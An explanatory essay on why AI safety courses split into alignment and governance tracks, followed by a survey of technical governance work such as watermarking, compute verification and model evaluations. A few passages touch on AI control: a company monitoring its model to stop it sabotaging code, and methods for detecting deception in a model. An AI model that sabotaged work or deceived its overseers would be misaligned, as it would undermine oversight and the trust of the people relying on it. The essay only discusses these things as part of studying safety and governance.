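# Separate alignment and governance tracks in AI safety courses and fellowships

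## How one introductory course became two

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. For years it had no standard introduction, and newcomers read whatever blog posts they found or asked a researcher to explain the basics. Since 2021 many have started with a free online reading course that a small group of organisers first ran from Cambridge, England. From 2022 the course had two versions, one on AI alignment and one on AI governance, and student groups elsewhere copied this arrangement.

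AI alignment, or technical alignment, is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. For example, engineers may train a system by rewarding some measurable result, and the system may find a way to score well without doing what they wanted. AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, norms, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Someone in governance might ask which tests a government should require before a company releases a model. Student groups give beginners looser definitions. AI Safety USC, which runs a student programme on both subjects, describes alignment as a system's ability to act in accordance with human goals, and governance as how society can manage the move to a world with AI. Defined this way, alignment is a property of a machine and governance is a task for society, which may partly explain why it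 seemed natural to teach them to different people.

An introductory course in this field consists mostly of reading and discussion rather than lectures. The organisers publish a list of readings arranged by week (the syllabus, or curriculum), sort the people they accept into groups of about five, and give each group a facilitator who leads a weekly discussion. Most courses end with a small project. A track is either a separate course on one subject or a separate admission category for that subject within a larger programme.

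Organisers use the word "fellowship" for two different things. One is a part-time reading programme, such as the introductory fellowship run by OAISI, the student AI safety group at Oxford, which takes two hours a week for six weeks in groups of five to eight. The other is a mentored research programme. In one of these, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, ten fellows spent three months in Cape Town, ending in April 2026, doing research under mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, and about one applicant in a hundred got a place. Research fellowships often divide their fellows into groups, each working under one mentor or team, which some programmes call "streams" and others call "tracks". Many have also asked applicants to choose between technical research and governance or policy.

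### The course of 2021

Late in 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or a blog post. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members learned little from explaining the same ideas again. Dewi Erwan was an organiser at EA Cambridge, the local group of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge doctoral student working on the foundations of alignment, and Ngo offered to put together a structured syllabus. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it in two groups of five between January and March 2021.

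Erwan then opened a second round to anyone online. He expected about fifty applications and got more than 250. The organisers grouped participants by preparation before anyone split the course by subject. They ranked the people they accepted by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and formed discussion groups from people with similar rankings.

In October 2021, Ngo published the revised syllabus in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) and invited applications for a third round. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Ngo put the latest cohort at around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The first half of the course covered arguments for worrying about AGI, and the second half mainly covered proposed technical solutions. Week 7, the last week of readings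 before the projects, covered governance, with four texts that would take a little over two hours to read. Ngo expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, but meant it to be accessible to people without a machine learning background.

Some people in the summer round had wanted more governance, so the organisers put together a short substitute for the final three weeks, which a few groups read. Only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. One participant complained afterwards that the governance material seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge. Still, the organisers meant to do the same again. When a reader asked about a governance track in the comments on Ngo's post, the reply was a rough reading list to replace weeks 5 to 7, so everyone would have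 read the same first four weeks.

### A second syllabus

That plan lasted about a month. By 29 November 2021, organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, had designed a complete governance syllabus with Ngo's help. They announced it as *AI Governance Fundamentals curriculum and application*, an 11-week online course with eight weeks of readings, group discussions and talks, and a four-week project, at two to four hours a week.

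The organisers' reason was that there was "currently no scalable introduction to the field" that combined breadth, depth, accountability and information about careers, and that even a few of these were hard to find together. Careers mattered a good deal to them. When someone asked about later rounds under the copy of the announcement now titled *AI Governance Course*, an organiser suggested starting the readings right away, because a six-month delay could be a setback for someone considering a career change.

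This is a good reason for teaching more governance, but a weaker one for teaching it in a separate course, because a longer governance section in the joint course would have met part of the same need. It does explain why a few substitute weeks no longer seemed enough, since three weeks of reading can't give someone both breadth and depth in a new field.

The format of the first course also made a second one easy to create. The founder of RAISE, an earlier attempt to build an online AI safety course, left a comment under Ngo's post asking why the Cambridge course was succeeding where his own project had not. He thought it was because Ngo and Erwan used existing texts instead of writing their own, which made the work orders of magnitude easier. Ngo agreed that this was the immediate cause. He had borrowed the format from effective altruism's university programmes and had no time to write much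 new material. A course of that kind is largely a reading list plus people willing to lead discussions, so once the Cambridge team had a system for applications and groups, adding another subject meant finding another reading list and a few more facilitators.

The third round ran from January to March 2022 with two tracks. The organisers aimed the alignment track at people from mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research, and the governance track at people considering a career in policy or governance. They expected the governance track to be accessible to people from a wider range of academic subjects. Applicants could state which track they preferred.

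The people who designed the courses were less clearly divided between the two fields. Ngo wrote the alignment syllabus and helped with the governance one. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind and by then worked on OpenAI's policy team.

It is hard to establish how many people took each track. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the programme with Erwan, gave totals of 15 participants in the first round, 230 in the second and 520 in the third in a job advertisement, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, posted as Jamie B (2022). His 230 is well above Ngo's 150 and closer to the number who applied. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* later gave 450 applications and 342 offers for the alignment course alone. If the 520 covers both tracks, about a third of the places went to governance, but this estimate is unreliable because it combines figures from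 two sources that evidently count in different ways.

### BlueDot Impact takes over

By August 2022, about 650 people had registered interest in a fourth round, before any of the usual promotion, and the administration was becoming hard to manage. Assigning people to discussion groups alone took about 80 hours a week for two or three weeks at the start of each round. That month Bernardi, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that would only run courses. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) attributed the decision to the sharp growth in demand and recalled that a philanthropic foundation provided a seed grant. He also said he did the work because reaching the front of the field had taken him four years, and he thought others needed a faster way.

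BlueDot took over both courses and scheduled them separately. It advertised an alignment round for February to April 2023, with applications due by 5 January. The organisers wrote that they were most excited about applicants in a strong position to pursue technical alignment research, such as professional software engineers and students of computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. They still expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. A governance course would follow, for which they expected a different mix of people.

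The organisers later advertised a governance round, which ran from July to September 2023. It was for people with policy experience, people exploring governance early in their careers, and people with a technical background who wanted to use their skills in governance. The organisers again expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions. In 2022 people had applied to a single programme with one form and stated a preference, but in 2023 the two courses had separate calls for applications, months apart, with different descriptions of suitable applicants.

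A governance track ran for a full round under EA Cambridge before BlueDot Impact existed. BlueDot's *About us* dates the first AI safety course to 2022 and the expansion into governance to 2023. The company did design a new governance course in 2023, but the split happened a year earlier than its timeline suggests.

The two reading lists then spread to other groups. Early in 2024 BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its syllabuses to run their own courses. Some kept the division between alignment and governance. *Intro Seminars*, a template website for student groups, provides for a seminar on each, and the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, founded in 2023, likewise offered local programmes on two main subjects. Harvard and MIT students adapted the Cambridge alignment course into an introductory fellowship with about 130 people in 13 weekly reading groups, according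 to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

Other organisers kept more material common to both tracks. The Oxford programme of early 2025 had three shared weeks before fellows chose a technical or a governance track, which is close to what the Cambridge organisers had first planned in October 2021. MIT's student group, MAIA, still covers both technical safety and policy in one introduction, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023) describes BlueDot's two courses as starting with similar material, including the same video on how ChatGPT works, before the governance course moves on to regulation. BlueDot Impact now recommends a joint course on strategy before its specialised ones.

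### Two claims about the split

One claim is that the split trained two communities with different pictures of the problem. Each course taught which problems matter and how they relate. On this account, people who took the alignment course came to see AI risk mainly as an unsolved research problem, people who took the governance course came to see it mainly as a matter of incentives, institutions and rules, and each group knew the other's work only from a week of readings.

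The other claim concerns technical governance, meaning technical analysis and tool-building in support of governance, which needs both kinds of knowledge. It includes much of compute governance, which uses the chips and data centres that AI needs as a point of monitoring or control, and much of evaluations policy, meaning the rules on which tests AI models must undergo, who runs them and what follows from the results. The claim is that if one course prepared engineers for alignment research and the other prepared policy people for policy, someone who wanted to design such tests, or to work out how a government could verify what a data centre was doing, had no obvious place to learn. BlueDot did invite technical people into its 2023 governance course, but how useful it was to them depends on what was in the readings.

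Both claims are plausible but hard to test, because the people who chose different courses already differed. The organisers intended this, and asked software engineers and physics students to apply for alignment and policy staff to apply for governance. Even if a survey found that alumni of the two courses disagree about which risks matter most, engineers and lawyers who had never heard of either course might disagree in the same way. This selection effect probably accounts for a large part of whatever gap exists.

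In a follow-up of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot counted 105 alumni who had moved into roughly full-time AI safety work since they were accepted. Of these, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be doing this work without the course, but it based this on comparing old application forms with later careers and survey answers, and it had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part.

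The most informative people would be those outside each course's intended audience, such as a software engineer who took governance or a policy student who spent eight weeks on alignment. The organisers estimated that there were a good many of them. If an engineer finished the governance course with views like those of the policy staff and unlike those of engineers who took alignment, that would be some evidence that the course itself had shaped those views. The evidence would be limited, because the engineer had also chosen that course.

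## Arguments for and against teaching alignment and governance separately

Defenders of separate tracks can argue that alignment and governance require different preparation, that their students go on to different employers, that an introductory course has few hours, and that discussion groups go better when members know roughly the same things. These claims are all at least partly true, but some of them are reasons to sort students into groups and don't show whether the groups need different syllabuses.

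### The case for two courses

The most obvious difference between the tracks is the preparation they require. Ngo's 2021 syllabus, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, began with an optional week on machine learning for newcomers, and by week 5 the readings included a paper on training AI systems to do complex tasks by breaking them into simpler ones. In *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot told applicants that they did not need programming or machine learning skills. Looking back on his years running the courses, Bernardi estimated that teaching machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work. The course took five hours a week for eight weeks, which is too short to close that gap.

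Lack of background is mostly a problem for governance students, though. A lawyer can't follow much of an alignment paper, while an engineer can read a proposal for licensing AI developers without special preparation, even if she misjudges how a ministry would receive it. This is a good reason to keep unprepared students out of the harder alignment weeks, but a weaker reason to leave governance out of engineers' reading.

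The two tracks also tend to lead to different employers. BlueDot Impact's *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course*, a guide for people finishing a shorter course, lists where people on each track often go on to work. The alignment list includes safety teams at AI companies and organisations that test models, while the governance list includes think tanks, advocacy groups and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study advanced AI. But the alignment list also includes technical policy roles and "building technical governance solutions", and the governance list includes teams that implement technical policy. BlueDot evidently expected both courses to lead to some of the same jobs, and the lists don't show which course prepares people better for them.

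The shortage of time is the best of the four arguments for separate tracks. Dividing the 40 hours of an eight-week course evenly would leave 20 hours for each subject, and someone who already knows that she wants to do alignment research could reasonably object to spending half the course on export controls. But this only shows that a short course has to specialise in something. An organiser could also build the course around testing AI models and include some machine learning and some regulation.

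Bernardi concluded from the old Cambridge reading group that an event meant for everyone suits no one. After the summer 2021 round, 15 of the 28 facilitators answered a survey, and they generally thought it important to match participants in discussion groups by expertise. The organisers had done this without splitting the course, however. BlueDot later advertised mixed expertise instead, telling governance applicants that the others in their group would bring "a wealth of different expertise". The facilitators' preference was an impression and BlueDot's statement was promotional copy, and neither was based on a comparison of matched groups with mixed ones.

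### What each side takes for granted

The case against separation is that each field depends on results from the other. A governance student who reads that regulators should require safety tests may assume that good tests exist. An alignment student who reads about a promising training method may assume that companies will use it. If nobody in the discussion group knows enough to question the assumption, the student may carry it into a job.

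The technical tools needed to carry out governance proposals are often lacking, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote in the 33-author survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay from Transluce, which builds tools for measuring how AI systems behave, gives an example from the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardized protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art". Until reproducible test suites exist, developers will largely decide how to measure their own systems, and regulators will struggle to compare the results.

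Alignment research has the opposite problem, because a method makes no difference until a company adopts it. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* argues that safety research is less likely to succeed if the groups building powerful systems have no way to put it into practice, and that giving them a way looks a lot like a governance problem. The Transluce essay argues that without outside incentives, safety work inside a company depends on its leaders' priorities, which are ultimately set by commercial pressure and competition.

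Each field also affects what the other should work on. A commenter on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance* (EAs are effective altruists) observed that if alignment is very difficult, the most important governance work is probably whatever helps ensure that someone solves it. If alignment is easier, governance researchers can presumably spend more time on other things, such as misuse. A governance student therefore needs a view on how hard alignment is, or has to rely on someone else's.

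Alignment and governance can depend on each other without every beginner needing to study both. A health ministry relies on epidemiologists, though few of its lawyers have taken a course in epidemiology. This works when some people understand both sides well enough to notice a false assumption and the others listen to them. The strength of the objection to separate tracks depends on whether the split reduced the number of such people.

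### Watermarking

Ben Bucknall, one of the survey's two lead authors, often uses watermarking as an example of a mismatch between what policymakers want and what the technology can do. A watermark is a signal in AI output that people can't perceive but a detector program can find. In text, the signal is in the choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible candidates for the next word, and the company can bias the choice according to a secret pattern. One word isn't enough to reveal the pattern, but over several hundred words, a detector that has the pattern can calculate whether it appears more often than it would by chance.

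Reuel and colleagues cite documents promoting watermarking from the White House, the G7 leaders and the British government in 2023, and from the Council of the European Union in 2024. In a 2025 talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall said nobody was certain that a watermark could survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. He also thought policymakers had not settled what watermarking was for, especially in text, which anyone can reword. The people a watermarking rule is most meant to catch have the most reason to reword it. For example, a student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote his essay can have another program paraphrase it, which will remove many of the word choices that carried the signal.

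Bucknall describes policymaking as a ladder from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with each rung requiring more technical expertise. It was easy to agree on the principle that people should be able to tell what a machine produced. The EU wrote it into the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Article 50 obliges companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026), their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where technically feasible, a qualification that suggests the drafters were aware of the difficulty.

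The details came much later, in a voluntary code that independent experts had drawn up. It was published on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the obligation took effect (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). According to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, an explainer from a French technology news site, the experts called for at least two methods because no single one meets the law's requirements. One is a digitally signed label attached to the file, which can hold detailed information but may disappear when someone converts the file, takes a screenshot or republishes it. The other is a watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove but holds less. The label needs a file format that can carry it, so plain text copied out of a chat window probably has to rely on the watermark, which Bucknall doubted.

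Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (the law firm Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026). But on the day of the deadline, Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Without a detector, a watermark is of little use to a teacher with a suspicious essay. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed and "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

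The order of events supports Bucknall's complaint. Governments promoted the technique in 2023, the EU required marking in 2024, and in 2026 experts published what it should consist of. The Transluce essay describes a case in which the technical work came first. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fuel.

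The watermarking case is weaker evidence about courses. Most of the officials who backed watermarking in 2023 had probably never heard of the Cambridge programme and would have backed the idea anyway. The case is a good example of what happens when officials learn the technical facts late, but separate courses for beginners may have had nothing to do with the delay.

### How much technical knowledge governance needs

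Bernardi used the same example to support nearly the opposite conclusion. In a short note written as he moved from running the courses into AI policy, he said he thought governance work mostly doesn't need a technical background. In his view, it helps to know how AI companies train, test and release their models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news, none of which an online machine learning course teaches. He thought it better to have a few friends who are engineers and ask them about their work or, with more effort, to take a job at an AI company, technical or not.

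He did want governance people to do some technical reading. On watermarking, he thought policymakers should be able to read a few papers and understand that it tags a model's output and that no tested, reliable method existed. In his experience, the people who go wrong use the word without being able to name a method or say how reliable it is. Reading a few papers takes perhaps an evening and would have been enough to raise Bucknall's doubt about reliability.

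Bernardi had worked as a machine learning engineer and briefly as a researcher, so he already had the background that he thought others could do without, and he may underrate how much it helped him with those papers. But *How to get technological knowledge on AI/ML*, a guide to learning the subject without a technical background, comes to a similar view. Its author spent about a month on a well-known online machine learning course by Andrew Ng, found it quite advanced, and thought that people going into governance might not need it, but still recommended it to anyone with the time.

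The usual answer to Bernardi is that policy organisations want technical people and can't find enough of them. BlueDot Impact told its students that people with both technical and policy expertise were "highly sought after". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative runs a programme of technical research meant to affect governance directly, and it asks applicants from policy or law to have a clear technical background too. A lack of technical knowledge can also change policy decisions. In one second-hand account, an influential policymaker did not know that fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model) takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to support restricting the open release of some models.

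That story fits Bernardi's view as well as it fits his critics' view, because a friend could have explained the point over lunch. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different jobs in mind. Bucknall gives the example of compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Technical experts work out which computing to count and return with several options, which may cover very different numbers of models. Officials who wanted to cover only a handful ask for a higher threshold, and the experts revise the options. An official can take part in this exchange with the kind of knowledge Bernardi describes, but whoever drafts the options needs an engineer's training and enough sense of policy to understand why officials care how many models the rule covers.

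This suggests that a governance course needs only a little machine learning. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a BlueDot course for people who had to learn the subject quickly, took roughly this approach. Applicants needed to understand basic ideas such as neural networks and the role of algorithms, data and computing power in AI progress, and BlueDot pointed anyone who didn't to an introductory course. But a basic grasp of the technology isn't enough for a policy student to draft the options for a threshold. Engineers who learn some governance are more likely to be able to do this, but it is less clear where they were supposed to learn governance.

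### Three ways to arrange the teaching

With two tracks, each student spends all 40 hours on one subject, and the organisers need two reading lists and facilitators who each know one field. Students have to find the connections between the fields themselves. BlueDot Impact tried to help outside class by inviting people from both courses into one online community, because safety would require "shared context and coordination" between people with different skills, according to the AI Safety Fundamentals site. But optional activities reach only some students. In the summer 2021 round, about 30 of the 168 participants came to the average speaker event. Organisers can also mix people within a track, as BlueDot now does by recruiting both engineers and policy professionals for its *Frontier AI Governance* course.

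Another design has a shared core followed by specialisation. If three weeks of an eight-week course were shared, students would spend 15 hours together and 25 on their own subject. They would learn what the other group worries about, and could choose a track after seeing some of both. BlueDot does something similar across courses by advising students to take its strategy course first, as in *Technical AI Safety*. The drawbacks are less depth and, at least for the first few weeks, mixed groups.

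Much also depends on who chooses the core readings. If an alignment researcher fills the three weeks with arguments about misaligned AGI, the governance students will leave with an alignment researcher's list of problems. The two groups might then agree more, but only because both had learned one side's view.

A third track, for technical governance, would give engineers who want to write policy-relevant tests an obvious course to take. By 2022 some people were describing this as a separate kind of work. The track would be hard to staff, since the early rounds had few governance specialists and probably even fewer who also knew about chips or test design. Its students would also come from different technical fields. Reuel and colleagues sort their open problems by the reader's expertise, and their seven categories include cryptography, cybersecurity and hardware engineering as well as machine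 learning.

A third track would also leave alignment and governance students knowing as little about each other's work as before. They might know even less, because engineers interested in policy would take the new course instead of joining their discussion groups.

The right design therefore depends on which problem the split caused. If it taught people to see different problems, a shared core should help, but a third track probably wouldn't. If it left people who wanted to do technical governance with nowhere to learn it, a third track is the obvious remedy, because three shared weeks would not teach anyone to design a test or check what a data centre is doing.

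### What each claim predicts

The table sets out what there should be in four kinds of evidence if each claim about the split is right.

| Evidence | If the split trained two communities | If technical governance had no place to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Syllabuses | The two reading lists share little, and each gives the other field a week or less. | Both lists may mention tests and compute rules, but neither teaches anyone how to design them. |
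| Applications | Applicants to the two courses hold fairly similar views about AI risk when they apply. | Engineers interested in policy hesitate between the courses or apply to both, and a programme that opens places in technical governance fills them easily. |
| Careers | Few alumni move into the other field or work with people in it. | Most people in compute governance and evaluations policy learned on the job or came from other fields, and few started with either course. |
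| Opinions | The two groups disagree more after the courses than before, even when the comparison is between engineers and other engineers. | There is no prediction about which risks people rank highest, but technical alumni say that they did not know this work existed or how to prepare for it. |

The best test of whether separate courses trained two communities is to compare the same people's opinions before and after the courses. If the two groups already disagreed just as much on their application forms, the courses probably didn't cause the disagreement. Separate careers are weaker evidence, because most engineers and lawyers would have gone to different employers without any course. The syllabuses are more useful for ruling the claim out, because courses that share most of their readings are unlikely to have taught different views of the problem.

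The claim about technical governance is easier to test by looking at careers than at applications. A rush of applicants for technical governance places would show that people wanted to learn it, but interest in the whole field grew quickly after 2022, so the rush might have little to do with a gap in the courses. If many of the people who now design tests or write compute rules began with the alignment or the governance course, beginners did have somewhere to go, even if no organiser had planned it that way. BlueDot says its graduates have gone on to METR, which tests AI models, and to the British and American AI safety institutes, but the guide that mentions them does not give numbers or describe their jobs.

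## Technical governance as a third kind of work

A 2022 essay, which AI Safety Fundamentals later reissued as a course reading, argued that people who saw only two ways to help with AI, technical alignment research and non-technical governance work, were overlooking technical work in governance. An engineer worried about AI could easily have seen only those two options at the time.

Under the essay's definition, technical governance work must be technical or draw heavily on technical expertise, and it must help mainly by improving the chances that governance measures succeed. This excludes recruiting people to solve technical safety problems, as well as work that helps mainly by solving them, such as training a model to be more honest. It also excludes an engineer's lobbying for a licensing law, unless the lobbying draws heavily on her engineering expertise.

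The argument for treating technical governance as a separate category starts from enforcement. A law or treaty that restricts AI development does little unless someone can catch violators and penalise or stop them. Governments and companies will also want the method of catching them to be affordable and to protect commercial and military secrets. The author knew of no acceptable way to tell whether a developer was training an unsafe system in a distant data centre, and thought engineers would have to invent one. The author compared this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses a wide range of equipment to check that countries comply with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

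One reader agreed that arms control had often depended on new ways of monitoring, such as the sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union placed at missile factories. But the reader added that engineers who worked on monitoring for the treaty banning nuclear tests reportedly aimed for more certainty than the politics required, which held up the negotiations and helped opponents claim that the guarantees were too weak.

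### From chips to standards

Most of the essay lists kinds of work, beginning with chips. A device on the network switches in a data centre could identify unusually large training runs, and a counter on each chip could help an agency monitor an organisation's computing. More drastically, a dead man's switch could interrupt a training run if the chips stopped receiving authorisation. Companies and governments would probably accept such devices only if they were cheap, secure and protective of private data. The devices would also need to resist tampering. The essay concedes that fully tamper-proof hardware might be infeasible, but suggests that making tampering prohibitively expensive at scale might be enough.

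Other engineers could write software for auditing models, or train image-recognition systems to find secret data centres in satellite pictures. People who know about heat and electromagnetism could look for the signals that hidden chips give off. The list also includes information security, forecasting, technical standards, advising policymakers, and managing or funding other people's technical projects.

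Writing standards fits the test well because someone has to turn a safety method into a specification precise enough for a law to refer to. Forecasting fits less well, since the author says it usually isn't engineering or classic technical research. It still qualifies because forecasters often have to understand hardware or software, for example to advise on how much computing power should bring a model under a rule.

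The author later added four subjects that the original had missed or underemphasised. These were model evaluations, which the original had covered only briefly, as auditing; AI control, meaning systems for overseeing and constraining AI that may not be trustworthy; forecasting hardware trends; and cooperative AI, which studies how to design AI systems that avoid costly failures to cooperate.

Control and cooperative AI are odd additions. A company that monitors its own model to stop it from sabotaging code is making the model safer directly, with or without a regulator. Under the essay's definition, control work should count as technical governance only when its main use is to make some rule or agreement workable. The additions seem to reflect what people in the field were doing more than they reflect that definition.

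### Counting the people

The essay cited one expert's estimate that about 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing this work with a focus on especially large-scale risks. An April 2023 update raised the figure to about 18 to 25, which was the author's guess. Most of the growth came from hiring at ARC Evals (the testing organisation that became METR) and Epoch (which studies trends in AI development). The update still counted five or fewer people working on hardware engineering.

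By another estimate, the whole AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. Technical governance would have been 2 to 4 per cent of the field. That percentage is rough because the two estimates come from different people using different definitions, but the group was tiny even if it is off by half.

The author warned that there weren't "yet very streamlined career pipelines" for most of this work and that contributing would often take significant initiative. The author advised newcomers to take an introductory course in engineering or information security, try a small side project, apply for funding, or write to researchers who had published relevant papers. AI Safety Fundamentals kept this advice in its own version, although one might have expected it to recommend one of its own courses.

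A 2025 tally of AI safety organisations is the nearest thing to a later headcount. It found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, but has no category for technical governance. Its technical list includes the three organisations it classes under evaluations, METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute, which have 100 people between them. Epoch is on both lists, with 25 people in total. Together, the four organisations have about 125 people, at least five times the 2023 guess.

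That sum is too crude to be a real estimate. It counts everyone the tally assigned to these teams, including people whose main interest may be safety research, and leaves out anyone who works on chips or standards elsewhere. The tally used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at one listed centre said it had about 18 technical staff rather than 10, while someone at another thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people were relevant. Still, the increase is large enough that some of it must be real. Three years after the essay, the tally still sorted every organisation into technical or non-technical and had to list Epoch twice.

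By mid-2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours had a separate guide to this work, *Technical governance*, which names computing power, evaluations, information security and hardware as subjects on which an expert can become known in government. It recommends experience on both the technical and the policy side but doesn't require it, and says that people with only a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations say about hiring, found signs of a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, though the evidence was thin and some of it was unpublished. The review's findings on governance were less certain than those on any other part of the field.

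Hardware is still the hardest part to enter. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to check what data centres are doing. It describes this field as still tiny and short of talent and money, and calls for engineers who design specialised chips, cryptographers, data-centre network engineers and veterans of arms control, among others. Few of these people would come across an introductory course in AI safety.

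### A map of the open problems

The essay listed jobs that someone could do, while Reuel and colleagues sorted problems in their 2024 survey. They use "technical" to cover the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and describe three ways such work helps. It can identify a need for rules, as when a researcher who tracks progress in video generation warns that deepfakes will get worse. It can inform a choice between rules, and it can enhance the options by supplying a way to enforce or comply with them.

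The taxonomy is a grid. The rows are capacities, or what people must be able to do to govern AI, and the columns are targets, the parts of an AI system or its use to which the capacities apply. The table gives simplified examples.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or copyrighted material in training data | Tell AI training from other kinds of computing | Build reliable tests | Measure effects on society |
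| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Provide researchers with computing power | Let outside auditors examine models | Share records of how people use a system |
| Verification | Check which data a developer used | Check where chips are and what they are computing | Check claims about a model's properties | Make audits checkable |
| Security | Stop people from extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of models | Make models hard to modify for misuse |

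Two more capacities apply to every column. Operationalisation means turning goals and legal requirements into concrete procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring means following how AI is developing and what it affects, which includes Epoch's work on trends.

The Data Provenance Initiative fits easily into the grid as assessment of data. It audited datasets that developers use to adjust models after the main training, and catalogued their sources, creators and licences. Its main purpose is to help developers respect creators' rights, which is far from the large-scale risks that the 2022 essay was about. The essay's headcount left out people who did similar work for other reasons, and its author noted that there were significantly more of them. How small the field looks therefore depends a good deal on which concerns the count includes.

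Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a second project, a pilot in which the hardware engineering firm is building a system on a rack of Nvidia chips to check what they are computing. In the general scheme discussed at the Berkeley workshop, the operator of a data centre declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors attach devices that can be added to an existing building, such as network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. A separate cluster of computers, allowed to send out very little information, then checks the declaration. Amodo's version does this partly by recomputation, repeating declared work to see whether the results match. If it worked, an inspector might confirm that a data centre was only running finished models and not training new ones, without taking a copy of any model.

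This is verification of compute, with some verification of models when the claim is about which model is running. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the idea, and its account describes work in progress rather than results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI and concludes that significant research progress is needed before states could confidently verify compliance.

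The third project, compute security, is to build chips that resist tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for strong protection against physical attacks by opponents with up to a state's resources. The mechanisms must also keep the chip owner's data private and work with many chip and network designs. A chip's report of its own workload is useless if the owner can change it, so people working on verification often depend on people working on security.

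Reuel and colleagues say that their list of capacities is not exhaustive and that the capacities can overlap, and they do not claim that all the tools are feasible. The grid is useful for seeing how many different skills technical governance requires. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular piece of research is governance, because it starts from problems that the researchers had already judged relevant.

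### Borderline work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by finding security flaws in software that other people depend on. It clearly passes the first part of the essay's test, but whether it passes the second depends on how the result is used. If a government, or a company under its published safety policy, uses the result to decide whether the model can be released, the evaluation makes a rule work. If engineers use the result only to choose what to fix in the next round of training, the evaluation is ordinary safety research.

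The two uses also need different things from a test. If a model fails to write working attack code, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, so the test can only set a lower bound on what the model can do. An engineer looking for faults can accept this because every fault she finds is useful, but it is a much bigger problem for an official who has to approve a release because the testers found nothing. Work on how far to trust a negative result is therefore one of the clearest cases of technical governance within evaluations. One approach is to build a small model with a known bad property and see whether the test detects it, though Reuel and colleagues doubt that this would help with properties that only the most capable models have.

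Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is harder to classify. Most people would call it alignment research, and a method for detecting deception in a model would be useful to its developer even if no government ever regulated AI. But Reuel and colleagues include it among their open problems because it might make up for the limits of testing a model from the outside. They also say that interpretability methods remain largely untested in practice and inevitably simplify the system they describe. An auditor would need to know how much a method leaves out, and would need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

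A reasonable way to apply the test is to ask how much of the work's value would remain if there were no rules to enforce. Most interpretability research would keep most of its value, so it fails the test. A tool that lets an auditor confirm one claim about a model's internals without copying the model would lose nearly all of its value, so it passes. Many projects fall in between, and the researchers may not know whether their work will matter more for enforcing rules or for other purposes.

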